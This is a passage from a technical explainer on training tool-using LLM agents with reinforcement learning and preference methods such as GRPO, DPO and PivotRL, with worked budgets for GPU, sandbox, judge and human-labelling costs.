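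These results apply when an episode's value is the sum of its steps. Ren and Xie also study tasks that succeed only if every step is right. They prove that the number of stored episodes needed to learn such a task can be proportional to 2ᴴ, where H is the number of steps. For 20 steps, 2ᴴ is about a million. Nearly all the episodes fail, and a failure with one wrong step looks the same as a failure with ten. A pass-or-fail test of a long task is somewhat similar. A pre-trained agent that already succeeds in a quarter of its attempts is far from the worst case, which is one reason to do supervised training first.

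### What coverage requires

Coverage compares how often the trained policy takes an action in a given state with how often that action appears in the data for that state. C is the largest ratio of the first frequency to the second. If the trained policy always asks for confirmation on the order page and the agents that produced the data did so half the time, the ratio is 2. If they did so once in a thousand visits, the ratio is 1,000, and the bound on the number of episodes is 500 times as large.

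These theorems require coverage only for single actions, not for whole episodes. Suppose an agent has to make the right choice 20 times and the data contain each right choice half the time. The coverage ratio for each action can be as low as 2, while the ratio for the complete sequence is 2²⁰, or about a million.

That advantage depends on different histories leading to the same state, but a language model's state is usually the whole conversation so far. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of single actions is then roughly equivalent to coverage of whole episodes, because the last state contains everything before it. An agent's database is more compact, and two different conversations can leave it in the same condition. But the database alone doesn't fully describe the state, because a customer's reaction to a refund depends on what the agent said earlier.

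Coverage is most likely to fail for rare and irreversible actions. A shop that records its live agent will have few examples of mistaken refunds, because its safeguards prevent most of them, and it cannot issue more as an experiment. The algorithm by Ren and Xie partly avoids this problem by using pessimistic estimates for actions that the data don't cover. It needs good coverage only of the best policy, so a harmful action can stay rare in the data as long as the best policy never takes it. The simpler method by Jia and colleagues needs coverage of every policy that training might produce.

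Pessimism doesn't help when the right action is rare, such as refusing a refund that looks fraudulent. The guarantees also concern average reward, so if fraud occurs in one conversation in 10,000, an agent that always gets it wrong loses almost no average reward, even though the shop may care most about those cases. In a sandbox, the developer can create coverage by making fraud common and starting many episodes just before the decision.

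### What multi-turn training improves

Better credit should lead to better individual actions. Ordinary multi-turn training often doesn't improve them, according to *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers put a 4-billion-parameter model in the same situations before and after GRPO training and drew 16 actions from each version. They used two tasks in which a program can score a single action. In FrozenLake, a small grid puzzle, they calculated the exact value of every move. In DeepCoder-MT, a coding task, they ran the code from each turn against unit tests.

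The trained model acted better in only 42.8% of FrozenLake situations and 46.8% of coding ones. The coding figure may slightly understate the model's performance, since an exploratory turn can fail the tests and still provide useful information. FrozenLake doesn't have this problem, and the result there was worse.

Training helped mainly after something had gone wrong. When Zhu and colleagues inserted a mistake, the trained model's next action was better in 65.7% of FrozenLake cases and 67.3% of coding cases. The trained model went on to finish 51.3% of the FrozenLake puzzles, compared with 38.6% for the untrained model, and 38.5% of the coding tasks, compared with 22.9%.

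Recovering from mistakes takes turns, so the gains shrink when the agent has few. This table gives the share of tasks that the model solved in at least one of eight attempts, before and after training:

| Task | A quarter of the usual turns | All the usual turns |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 30.3% → 28.7% | 61.6% → 72.4% |
| DeepCoder-MT | 34.0% → 29.2% | 48.3% → 59.0% |
| BFCL (tool calls) | 3.0% → 2.5% | 26.4% → 30.2% |
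| InterCode-SQL (database queries) | 23.1% → 23.1% | 33.5% → 46.0% |

With a quarter of the turns, training made no difference on one task and slightly lowered the score on the other three. A company that trains an agent with a high turn limit and then deploys it with a low one to save money could lose all the benefit of the training.

Irreversible actions create the same risk even when the agent has unlimited turns, because being good at recovering from mistakes doesn't help once it has refunded the wrong customer's card. The agent's total success rate can rise while its first attempts at refunds get no better, and a developer who tracks only the total won't notice.

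Finer-grained credit helped where it was accurate. On FrozenLake, GiGPO raised the score to 38.4% when the agent had a quarter of the turns, and rewards based on the exact value of each move also made results more consistent across turn limits. On BFCL, where nobody can calculate exact values, GiGPO scored 3.4%, barely better than GRPO's 2.5%.

Zhu and colleagues had more success with a simpler change, which they call BudgetMix. For each task, the training system picks a random limit between 10% and 100% of the usual number of turns, tells the agent the limit, and gives no reward to an episode that exceeds it. A tight limit leaves less room for retries, so early decisions matter more. Across both model sizes, three training algorithms and four tasks, BudgetMix raised scores by an average of 7.5 points when agents were allowed a quarter of the usual turns, and by about one point when they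 were allowed all of them. It needs no judge or turn labels. The limit averages about 55% of the usual number of turns, so training may also use fewer tokens and less sandbox time.

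## Training on stored episodes instead of new ones

DPO avoids the repeated rollouts of PPO and GRPO by training the agent on episodes the developer has already recorded, so the agent learns only from the situations in those recordings.

### How DPO replaces the reward model

Under the usual penalty, the best policy reweights responses by exp(r/β), as explained earlier. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged this rule to recover the reward from the policy:

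r = β × log(policy probability / starting probability) + constant

The constant is the same for every response to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels:

loss = −log sigmoid(β × (L(preferred) − L(rejected)))

L is the log ratio of a response, log(policy probability / starting probability). The developer can calculate every term from stored responses, so DPO needs no reward model.

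### Why tool results drop out of the loss

An agent's trajectory also contains text that the agent did not write. Let aₜ be what the agent writes in turn t, oₜ the tool result or customer reply that comes back, and hₜ everything before that turn. The probability of the trajectory is a product over its turns:

P(trajectory) = product over t of [π(aₜ | hₜ) × E(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ)]

Here π is the model's probability of writing aₜ, and E is the environment's probability of returning oₜ. Nobody can calculate E for a real customer. But E depends only on what has happened so far, not on which model wrote the calls, so it is the same for the policy and the starting model. Dividing one trajectory probability by the other cancels every E:

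L(trajectory) = sum over t of log(π_policy(aₜ | hₜ) / π_start(aₜ | hₜ))

*MiroThinker* (2025), which describes a web-research agent from the company MiroMind, uses this form of the loss. The recorded tool results stay in the model's input because later turns depend on them, but the loss covers only the agent's reasoning and tool calls.

Suppose two recorded kettle episodes begin with the same lookup. The agent then asks for confirmation in the preferred episode and refunds at once in the rejected one. Training uses these recordings and never calls the payment service. After some training, the policy is 1.5 times as likely as the starting model to ask for confirmation and half as likely to refund at once, while its other probabilities are unchanged. The log ratios are ln 1.5 and ln 0.5, which differ by ln 3, or 1.10. With β = 1, the policy now implies a 75% chance that the labeller prefers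 the episode in which the agent asks for confirmation, up from 50% before training.

The cancellation is exact, but the link between log ratio and reward is looser than for chat because a policy cannot change the odds that a payment service times out. If two agents behave identically and a timeout ruins one episode, the loss still penalizes everything that agent wrote after the timeout.

### Which costs remain

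A developer who trains on stored pairs doesn't have to score live episodes or rerun the same tools in every round, but still has to produce and label the episodes and process long trajectories during the update.

For 10,000 pairs of 50,000-token trajectories, the training updates are the cheapest part. Under the earlier assumptions for an 8-billion-parameter model, training on both trajectories in each pair and running the frozen starting model over them once takes about 80 hours on one processor, or $200. Real runs are less efficient, but producing the 20,000 episodes at $1.50 each costs $30,000, and human labels would cost several times that.

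### Three ways to build a pair

The cost of a pair depends mainly on how much software has to run to produce it.

ETO (exploration-based trajectory optimisation), a 2024 method, pairs an expert's successful trajectory with a worse one from the model being trained. Each new attempt by the model is a complete episode run in its own sandbox. MiroThinker also compares whole trajectories, preferring those that reach the correct answer. It keeps rejected trajectories only if they give a valid final answer, so that the model doesn't merely learn to avoid broken output.

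IPR (iterative step-level process refinement), also from 2024, starts partway through an expert's trajectory. The model chooses a different action and finishes the episode, and the loss compares its continuation with the expert's. This requires a sandbox in the state it had at that turn, and estimating how good an action was usually takes several continuations.

Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, add comparisons of short groups of actions, such as finding an apple and cleaning it. Their method, Hierarchical Preference Learning (HPL), splits an expert's trajectory into groups and has the model write an alternative of the same length for each. It then runs five continuations from the end of each group to estimate its value. They timed the methods on ALFWorld, the household simulation, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

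| Pairs | Model calls | Making the data | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectories (ETO) | 30,000 | 1 h 7 min | 13 min |
| Continuations from single steps (IPR) | 750,000 | 6 h 13 min | 26 min |
| Groups of actions (HPL) | 221,000 | 3 h 21 min | 26 min |

HPL also trains on the other two kinds of pair, so generating all its data from scratch would take nearly 11 hours on this setup. Single-step comparisons improved results little for the compute they required. IPR used 25 times as many model calls as ETO, but with a 7-billion-parameter model it averaged 63.8 across three benchmarks, compared with 63.5 for ETO.

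*RRO* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of alternatives to test. The system samples one action at a time, estimates its chance of success from several continuations, and stops once an action does at least as well as the one before it in the episode. It then pairs the best sampled action with the worst. On WebShop, a 2-billion-parameter model scored 62.9 with an average of 1.86 samples, compared with 61.2 when the system always took five. Each sample still needs its own continuations. If the first sample meets the stopping rule, the compute used on its continuations produces no training pair, because there is no second action to compare.

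**A single action against an expert's.** Step-DPO, from 2024, compared single reasoning steps, but people or AI models had to label them. Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, avoid both labelling and execution:

1. They take one turn from an expert's trajectory, with its recorded history.
2. The current model writes four possible actions for that turn.
3. A program discards actions that it cannot read or that match the expert's, for example because they call the same tool with the same arguments.
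4. It pairs the expert's action with whichever remaining action the model considers most probable.

These actions are never executed, so a wrong refund uses only the tokens needed to write it. But the method treats any action that differs from the expert's as worse. If the expert looked up the order before reading the refund policy, training will discourage starting with the policy, even though an agent can reasonably do so.

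### Results with stored data

The published experiments use small datasets and modest hardware:

| Method | Stored data | Model and hardware | Supervised training only | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic-DPO, τ-bench retail | 3,786 pairs | 9 billion parameters, 4 A6000 GPUs | 21.7% | 41.4% |
| HPL, three-benchmark average | GPT-4o's successes and the model's own attempts | 7 billion, 8 A800 GPUs | 60.9 | 67.3 |
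| DEPO, BabyAI | 983 labelled trajectories | 7 billion, 8 A800 GPUs | 47% | 75% |
| MiroThinker, research tasks | Correct and incorrect trajectories | 30 billion | Baseline | 8–10 points higher, after online training too |

Of these four, only Agentic-DPO is compared directly with online training. GRPO, the online method, reached 40.0% on the same retail tasks, a difference within the variation between runs. Each Agentic-DPO update took 1.6 times as long as a supervised update, while each GRPO update took 13.6 times as long. For the same accuracy and number of updates, online training would therefore take about 8.5 times as long as training on stored data.

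The absolute scores should be read with some caution because the expert trajectories and the test both come from τ-bench's released retail material and may share tasks. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from comparing actions. Chen and Yuille calculate that the preference part of the first update is about ten times weaker than the part that imitates the expert. On StableToolBench, a tool-use benchmark, much of the improvement came from rewriting the expert data in several formats. For the 2-billion-parameter model, rewriting raised accuracy from 57.1% to 83.4%, and adding preferences raised it to 90.9%.

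HPL has no online baseline of its own, and it can be compared only loosely with the 7-billion-parameter online agents reported earlier, because those agents had higher turn limits. On ALFWorld, HPL succeeded on 83% to 84% of tasks, between GRPO's 77.6% and GiGPO's 90.8%. On WebShop, it succeeded on 35%, compared with 66% for GRPO. Even with the different turn limits, the WebShop gap is wide enough to suggest that training on stored data left HPL with a lot still to learn there.

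Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DEPO*, use stored data to make agents cheaper to run. They label single trajectories as desirable or undesirable, so they don't need pairs. A tree search with the DeepSeek-V3 model produces the trajectories, and the desirable ones must both score well and finish in fewer than seven steps. The loss adds a bonus for brevity:

bonus = α₁ / average tokens per step + α₂ / number of steps

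On BabyAI, a grid world with simple instructions, DEPO reduced an 8-billion-parameter model's tokens per episode by 61% relative to supervised training. Training on the same stored data without the bonus reduced them by 59%, so most of the reduction came from selecting short successful trajectories. With the 7-billion-parameter model, success rose from 58% without the bonus to 75% with it. This gain is surprisingly large, because the bonus changes the size of the first update by less than 1% for a typical five-step trajectory. Differences between training runs may explain part of it.

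MiroThinker's developers use stored pairs to prepare the model for online training. After supervised training and DPO, they continue with GRPO on live tools. The improvement of 8 to 10 points is relative to the supervised model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the preference stage. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) keeps the same order of stages for a newer version.

The labels in these four datasets come from task success, correct answers, or the actions of an expert, often another language model, rather than from people comparing trajectories. "Preference" here refers to the training loss. Judgements of tone or restraint would not be as cheap to collect. If people make them, the developer has to pay those people to read the trajectories, but can reuse the resulting pairs in many training runs.

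### What stored pairs leave out

The main objection to stored data is that training changes which situations the agent encounters. Suppose the updated agent always asks for confirmation, and some customers reply that they would rather have a replacement. If the old agent seldom asked, the data contain few such replies and little guidance on what to do next. The chance of reaching a situation the data don't cover grows with the length of the episode. If that chance is 5% at each turn, about 64% of 20-turn episodes will reach at least one.

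Length can also distort the loss, because L adds up log ratios over every token the agent wrote. Suppose a preferred trajectory has 2,000 such tokens and a rejected one has 10,000. If training makes each preferred token 0.1% more likely and each rejected token 0.1% less likely, L rises by about 2 for the preferred trajectory and falls by about 10 for the rejected one. The gap between them widens by about 12, but five-sixths of that apparent progress comes from tiny changes across the longer trajectory, and the model may have learned little about the decision that mattered.

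Comparing whole trajectories also has the problem described earlier for GRPO, that one mistake can count against every good turn in the episode. Identical turns cancel out in the DPO loss only if they follow the same history, so even a difference in a customer's wording stops later turns from canceling. The main advantage of pairs with a shared history over whole trajectories is that they limit the comparison to what happened after the split.

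Because the loss depends only on the difference between L values, training can make the preferred trajectory less likely if the rejected one falls further. Agentic-DPO and MiroThinker both add a supervised loss on the preferred behaviour to prevent this. When Chen and Yuille removed the supervised loss, the 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy on StableToolBench fell from 90.9% to 72.5%.

### Refreshing, rescaling and restarting

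A developer can keep the pairs current by replacing the rejected actions as the model improves. Agentic-DPO does this in up to five rounds. The 9-billion-parameter model performed best after one round, while the smallest model benefited from several and then began to overfit. Every pair still starts from an expert's history, so the new mistakes all occur in situations the expert reached. ETO can reach new situations by collecting new failures between rounds of training, but this requires running complete episodes again.

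Chen and Yuille adjust for length by dividing β by the square root of the longer action's token count. If one pair's actions are 100 times as long as another's, its β is ten times smaller, but its summed log ratio could be 100 times larger, so long actions may still have up to ten times the influence of short ones. DMPO, another method from 2024, also adds length normalisation to the preference model. HPL gives both groups in a pair the same number of actions, but the amount of text in each action can still vary.

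*PivotRL* (2026), from researchers at NVIDIA and UC Berkeley, combines stored histories with new actions. The starting model first tries several actions at each turn of an expert's trajectory. The method keeps only turns where some attempts succeed and others fail, and where the average success rate is low. During training, the current model writes new actions at those turns without having to finish the episode. A program or judge scores the actions, and GRPO updates the model.

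Choosing the turns matters because 71% of randomly selected turns gave no training signal. The developers also tried rewarding only exact copies of the expert's action, and the model scored 57.3% on τ²-Bench, slightly lower than with supervised training. PivotRL instead rewards any action that does the same job, such as a differently worded search.

| Benchmark | Starting model | Supervised training | PivotRL |
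|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 44.4% | 58.4% | 63.8% |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 5.4% | 13.8% | 20.0% |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 2.5% | 1.5% | 11.3% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs) | 19.1% | 37.4% | 32.7% |

PivotRL also left scores on mathematics, science and competitive programming about the same, while supervised training lowered them by an average of 9.5 points. The paper gives a theoretical reason. If 30% of the model's likely actions at a turn are acceptable and β is 1, the best policy raises that share to 54% without changing the relative odds among the acceptable actions. Supervised training instead concentrates probability on the one action the expert took.

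PivotRL reports accuracy competitive with full online training on SWE-Bench while generating a quarter as many turns. But SWE-Bench is the one benchmark in the table where supervised training beat PivotRL, and it did so without any rollouts. On this evidence, a developer who cared only about fixing software bugs would have little reason to choose PivotRL. The case for PivotRL is stronger for the other three tasks, or when the agent must keep its general abilities.

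### When new episodes repay their cost

Stored data work well when expert trajectories already cover the decisions that matter and a wrong action is easy to recognise at the turn where it happens. Much of the kettle case fits. The agent needs to check the order, ask for confirmation and enter the right amount, and a few hundred good recordings can show most of the ways a customer might respond. Stored data also avoid the risk of training on a live payment service when the developer has no safe copy of one.

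New episodes are more useful when the agent has to explore or recover from its own mistakes. After online training, MiroThinker made many more tool calls, trying several search strategies and checking intermediate results. Zhu and colleagues found that online training helped agents mainly after something had gone wrong, which successful expert trajectories seldom show. Chen and Yuille try to add such cases to recorded histories by inserting a wrong tool call and an error message. This teaches the agent to continue after a failed lookup, but not how to handle a refund already sent to the wrong customer.

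Whether the improvement is worth paying for depends on how much work the agent will do:

break-even gain in success rate = extra training cost / (number of tasks × value of one more success)

If online training costs an extra $50,000 and each additional success saves $2 of staff time, an agent that handles a million cases has to raise its success rate by 2.5 percentage points to recover the cost. With 50,000 cases, the rate would have to rise by 50 points, so stored data would almost certainly be the better choice.

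After training on stored pairs, the developer can decide what data to collect next by running a few hundred new episodes and looking at where the agent fails. If most failures happen in situations that the recordings cover, better pairs or labels may fix them without more new episodes. If the agent usually fails after reaching a state that no expert visited, more recordings of the same kind won't help, and the developer should start new episodes from those states.

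## Worked budgets for a chat model and a tool-using agent

Suppose two developers each fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model on preferences, one as a chat model and the other as a shop's customer-service agent. Both use 1,000 prompts or tasks, with eight attempts at each and five passes through the data, for 40,000 attempts per run. At 500 tokens per attempt, the chat run totals 20 million tokens. The agent's attempts average 50,000 tokens, so its run totals 2 billion.

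### Prices in late 2026

The budgets below use a price of $3 per GPU-hour. One-year contracts for Nvidia's H100 rose from $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026 (SemiAnalysis, *The Great GPU Shortage*). On 7 September, short rentals were $3.28 for an H100 and $4.56 for the newer H200 (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). In mid-October, an index of completed H100 rentals was at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, 2026, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*).

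E2B's *How do I calculate the price of a sandbox?* lists hourly rates of $0.0504 per processor core and $0.0162 per gibibyte of memory. A sandbox with four cores and 8 GiB therefore costs about 33 cents an hour.

Judges are now cheap to run. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists prices from $0.10 per million input tokens, a tenth of the $1 assumed in earlier examples, and $0.50 per million output tokens. In the recipe in Thinking Machines' *Agent RL*, a judge makes one call per criterion, and a task typically has three to eight criteria. With five, the agent's judge reads 10 billion tokens.

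### The two budgets

| Assumption | Chat | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs, all labelled by people | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Labelling time per pair, at $20 an hour | 2 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Tokens per attempt | 500 | 50,000 |
| Tokens the model writes per attempt | 300 | 10,000 |
| Writing speed per GPU, including waits | 2,500 tokens per second | 250 tokens per second |
| GPU speed for training and reward-model scoring | 200 trillion operations per second | The same |
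| Sandbox | None | 10 minutes, 4 cores, 8 GiB |
| Judge | 5 calls, each writing 500 tokens | The same |
| Monitoring | None | 20% of the cost of writing |

The $20 wage is an assumption, not a market price. Applied to the cost formula, these figures give:

| Part of the bill | Chat | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | $6,670 | $133,330 |
| Producing 20,000 attempts to label | $2 | $1,770 |
| Training the reward model | $2 | $360 |
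| Writing 40,000 attempts for training | $4 | $1,330 |
| Sandboxes for those attempts | None | $2,210 |
| Reward-model scores | $1 | $240 |
| Judge | $60 | $1,050 |
| Model updates | $5 | $970 |
| Monitoring | None | $400 |
| **Total** | **$6,744** | **$141,660** |

Human labels make up 99% of the chat budget and 94% of the agent's. Everything else costs $74 for chat and about $8,300 for the agent, more than 100 times as much. Few developers would pay for both a reward model and a judge, but dropping either one barely changes the total.

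The writing speed is the least certain assumption. It implies that about 15 episodes share each GPU and that each takes ten minutes. The assumed update speed may also be too high. In one run, Chen and colleagues found that the training GPUs reached only about 100 trillion operations per second, or 10.5% of their theoretical maximum. At that speed, the agent's updates would cost about $1,940.

An agent episode costs about 9 cents in this budget, compared with $1.50 in earlier examples, because the developer runs a copy of the shop and pays no tool fees. If each episode needed $1 of paid searches, the 60,000 episodes would cost $60,000 more.

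The table also leaves out the cost of building tasks. At $500 each, 1,000 tasks cost $500,000, more than three times everything else combined. Developers of coding agents can avoid this cost by using public collections. A developer who reuses purchased tasks in five runs pays $100,000 per run.

### What changes the total

Changing one assumption at a time gives these results for the agent:

| Change | Human labels | Everything else | Labels' share |
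|---|---|---|---|
| None | $133,300 | $8,300 | 94% |
| 16 episodes per task | $133,300 | $14,400 | 90% |
| Model with 32 billion parameters | $133,300 | $20,300 | 87% |
| Episodes of 100,000 tokens | $133,300 | $22,800 | 85% |
| People label 10% of pairs, a judge the rest | $13,300 | $8,800 | 60% |
| A judge labels every pair | None | $8,900 | 0% |

The share of labels that come from people matters most in the table. Once automated judges supply most of the labels, episode length matters most. Doubling it quadruples the cost of generating episodes, because the agent writes twice as much and only half as many episodes fit in a GPU's memory. The table holds labelling time constant, although people would probably need longer to read longer episodes.

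Longer episodes can also push a judge into a higher price band. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, notes that Haiku's prices rise fivefold above 100,000 tokens, while GPT-6 Luna has the same base prices and charges more only above 272,000. The row for 100,000-token episodes assumes Luna, at $2,050. Haiku would cost about $10,250, because the added instructions would put each call just over its 100,000-token threshold.

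With a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reading all 10 billion tokens at the full price of $2 per million would cost $20,000. Anthropic charges 5% of that price, or $0.10 per million tokens, for text the model has already processed and stored. If the judge reuses the stored trajectory for the other four criteria, reading costs about $4,800, plus any charge for storage.

Sandboxes are the largest item after labels, and a developer with its own machines can run them for much less. E2B charges for the processor cores and memory that a sandbox reserves, even while the sandbox waits for the model. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fit 512 coding environments on two machines, each with 128 cores and about 500 GB of memory. At E2B's rates, 512 four-core sandboxes would cost $170 an hour, while the cores and memory in those two machines would cost less than $30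 an hour.

### What published runs used

We can check the GPU part of the budget against published training runs. In the agent example, writing and updates take about 770 GPU-hours. Most of the runs below used tests for their rewards, so they didn't pay for human labels.

*Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that training an 8-billion-parameter agent took about 72 hours on four H200s. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports 168 to 401 GPU-hours per run for a 9-billion-parameter coding agent, with up to 80 tool calls per episode. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) describes two ways of training a tool-using agent on 1,800 tasks, which took 144 and 193 GPU-hours.

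Training a 32-billion-parameter model takes much more compute. The cloud company Together AI trained DeepSWE for six days on 64 H100s, using 4,500 software tasks. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports one coding run that took about 16 hours on 256 H100s.

| Run | Parameters | GPU-hours | Cost at the prices above |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* | Not given | 144–193, H200 | $660–880 |
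| *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* | 8 billion | 288, H200 | $1,300 |
| *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* | 9 billion | 168–401, MI355X | Not priced |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 32 billion | 4,096, H100 | $12,300 |
| Cao and colleagues | 32 billion | 4,601, H100 | $13,800 |
| Together AI's DeepSWE | 32 billion | About 9,200, H100 | $27,600 |
| Wu and colleagues | 14 billion | 9,200–12,300, A100 | Not priced |
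| Wu and colleagues | 32 billion | 18,400–24,600, A100 | Not priced |

The run by Cao and colleagues is the closest comparison, because they give enough detail to count the episodes. They ran 64,000 episodes, in 125 updates of 512 each. Scaled down to 40,000 episodes and a model a quarter of the size, their run would take about 720 GPU-hours, close to the 770 in the example. However, they capped episodes at 32,000 tokens, so the example may underestimate the GPU time needed for longer ones.

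Wu and colleagues' experiment comes closest to preference-based training. Their model compared pairs of its own failed attempts at the same task and gave a small extra reward to the better ones. With eight failures, a tournament schedule required 20 comparisons instead of 28. In the 14-billion-parameter setup, judging added 20% to training time.

Judging was a better use of compute than training for longer. On SWE-bench Verified, the model scored 33.2% after 270 updates with judging and 32.1% after 400 updates without it. But the gap is small, and scores varied by more than a point between repeated evaluations. The judge was also given the correct solution to each task, which a developer training for tone or restraint would not have.

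In *R2V Agent* (2026), DPO on stored trajectories took 12 to 16 hours on four H100s, or 48 to 64 GPU-hours. All the listed stages for one model on one benchmark come to roughly 58 to 81 GPU-hours, which would cost $170 to $240. The paper gives a total of 25 to 40 GPU-hours, but that appears to add up hours without counting the number of GPUs. Collecting all the trajectories for the project's three benchmarks cost another $200 to $500 in model fees.

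A project usually needs more than one run. The six coding runs in *Correctness vs Efficiency* used 24,576 GPU-hours in total, which cost about $74,000. Small trials are a cheaper way to choose settings. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) compares training variants using 48 H100-hours, or $144, for each.

### Attempts to reproduce open recipes

Reports of successful runs can omit costs that independent attempts reveal. *Reproducing OSS Agentic-RL Recipes* is a log of six attempts, two of which went well. In the clearest success, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on command-line tasks using four H100s raised its score on held-out tasks from about 15.5% to 51%. The 550 updates took eight to nine minutes each, for a total of roughly 310 GPU-hours, or $930. The held-out tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks, so the gain may be smaller on other work.

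Training on τ-bench's retail tasks improved the agent, but each update took about 20 minutes. An outside model played the customer, and the GPUs running the agent were almost idle while waiting for its replies. At that speed, 40,000 episodes would take 52 hours on four H100s, which is a bigger problem than the GPU cost of about $630. The simulated customer's fees would be extra.

Another attempt ended after agents got stuck, memory problems caused crashes and the reward kept oscillating. A fourth could not fully repeat the original experiment because most of its 8,770 training tasks were unpublished. The worked budget doesn't include the GPU time that failures like these use, or the engineers' time, which probably costs more.

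The developer never ran the remaining recipe because they had no sandbox service or prepared data. *slime coding_agent_rl* (2026) separately estimates its cost at $300 to $1,400 for sandboxes and $5,000 to $10,000 for GPUs. However, at the stated 33 to 50 hours on 64 H100s and $2.50 per GPU-hour, the GPUs would cost $5,300 to $8,000.

That covers 6,400 episodes, so each uses a third to half of a GPU-hour, compared with about a fiftieth in the worked example. The recipe runs only 64 episodes at a time on 64 GPUs, and the estimate is based on rounds of 20 to 30 minutes. At that GPU time per episode, the GPU bill for 40,000 episodes would be $40,000 to $60,000. How well a developer keeps the GPUs busy can therefore affect the cost more than the length or number of episodes.

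### What a frontier laboratory spends per task

The most quoted estimate for frontier models comes from Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks for AI laboratories. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, projected costs about a year ahead:

```
500,000 tokens × 64 episodes × $15 per million tokens = $480 per task per run
$480 × 5 uses = $2,400 per task
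```

In August 2025, Mechanize estimated that the average episode on a frontier task used about 100,000 tokens and expected that number to grow fivefold within a year. The group size of 64 episodes comes from the training of DeepSeek-R1. Mechanize concludes that laboratories should spend thousands of dollars on each task to avoid wasting training compute, though it would benefit if they followed that advice.

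The $15 was the retail price of output from Grok 4. Erdil and colleagues justify using it as an opportunity cost, since a laboratory could sell the same computing capacity to customers. That is reasonable when a laboratory has more customers than it can serve. Otherwise, training costs what the laboratory pays to run its hardware, which should be less than the retail price.

A discussion on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, includes a lower estimate of $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task, assuming 100 to 1,000 episodes at 10 cents to $1 each. One commenter thought this too low by a factor of 10 to 100, because a laboratory might run 100 updates with about 100 episodes each, for a total of 10,000. But those episodes would normally be spread over many tasks, as in the worked example, which has 40,000 episodes but only 40 per task.

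| Estimate | Episodes per task | Cost per episode | Compute per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, five uses | 320 | $7.50 | $2,400 |
| Redwood Research discussion | 100–1,000 | $0.10–$1 | $10–$1,000 |
| Commenter's reply | 10,000 | $0.10–$1 | $1,000–$10,000 |
| Cao and colleagues, one run | 14 | $0.22 | $3 |
| Worked example, GPUs for writing and updates | 40 | $0.06 | $2.30 |

The two main estimates use similar numbers of episodes, so they differ mainly in the cost per episode. That cost depends on the episode's length and on whether tokens are priced at retail rates or at the laboratory's own cost.

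Newer evidence is mixed. Chen and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that groups usually contain 8 or 16 episodes, with 64 for especially hard tasks such as writing GPU code. Their runs capped episodes at between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. With 16 episodes of 128,000 tokens, the Mechanize formula gives about $31 per run, or $154 over five uses. However, these experiments used open models, and laboratories may train their best models on much longer tasks.

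However, the formula counts each token once, while an agent rereads its history at every turn. Together AI reported a total cost of $130,000 for generating a large set of coding trajectories. The model read 452 billion tokens and wrote 2.91 billion. About 78% of the cost was for rereading stored text, even at a discounted price.

The trajectories it lists contain 6.7 billion tokens, so finished trajectories cost about $19 per million tokens. That is more than the $15 that Erdil and colleagues assumed, although this model's output cost $2 per million tokens. The $19 figure is too high if the bill also covered trajectories that were later discarded. At $19, five uses of a 500,000-token task would cost about $3,100, and the real retail cost would be higher because the amount of rereading grows faster than the trajectory's length.

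At retail prices, $2,400 is plausible for very long tasks. A laboratory that runs its own hardware pays much less for rereading because the text is already in memory, so its costs could easily fall within the lower range. None of these estimates comes from a laboratory's own accounts.

The advice to match spending on tasks to spending on compute also has different implications for smaller developers. Cao and colleagues used about $3 of GPU time per task. At that level, the advice implies spending a few dollars on each task, which means using public or automatically generated ones.

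### When labels cost more than compute

Dividing the rest of the bill by the price of a human label ($13.33 at $20 an hour, or $66.67 at $100) gives the number of pairs at which labels become the larger expense:

| Run | Other costs | Pairs at $20 an hour | Pairs at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on stored trajectories, as in *R2V Agent* | $240 | 18 | 4 |
| Worked example, 8 billion parameters | $8,300 | 620 | 125 |
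| DeepSWE, 32 billion parameters | $27,600 | 2,100 | 410 |
| 1,000 frontier tasks at the Mechanize estimate | $480,000 | 36,000 | 7,200 |

Most developers who ask people to compare whole trajectories will therefore spend more on labels than on compute. A frontier laboratory will probably spend more on compute unless it buys tens of thousands of labels or hires expensive experts.

Compute makes up a larger share of the total cost when the developer repeats the training run, because the labels and the reward model can be reused. In the worked example, each further run costs about $6,100. The developer would have to train the agent 22 times before all the other costs together matched the cost of the original 10,000 labels, and would probably need some new labels well before then as the agent's behaviour changed.
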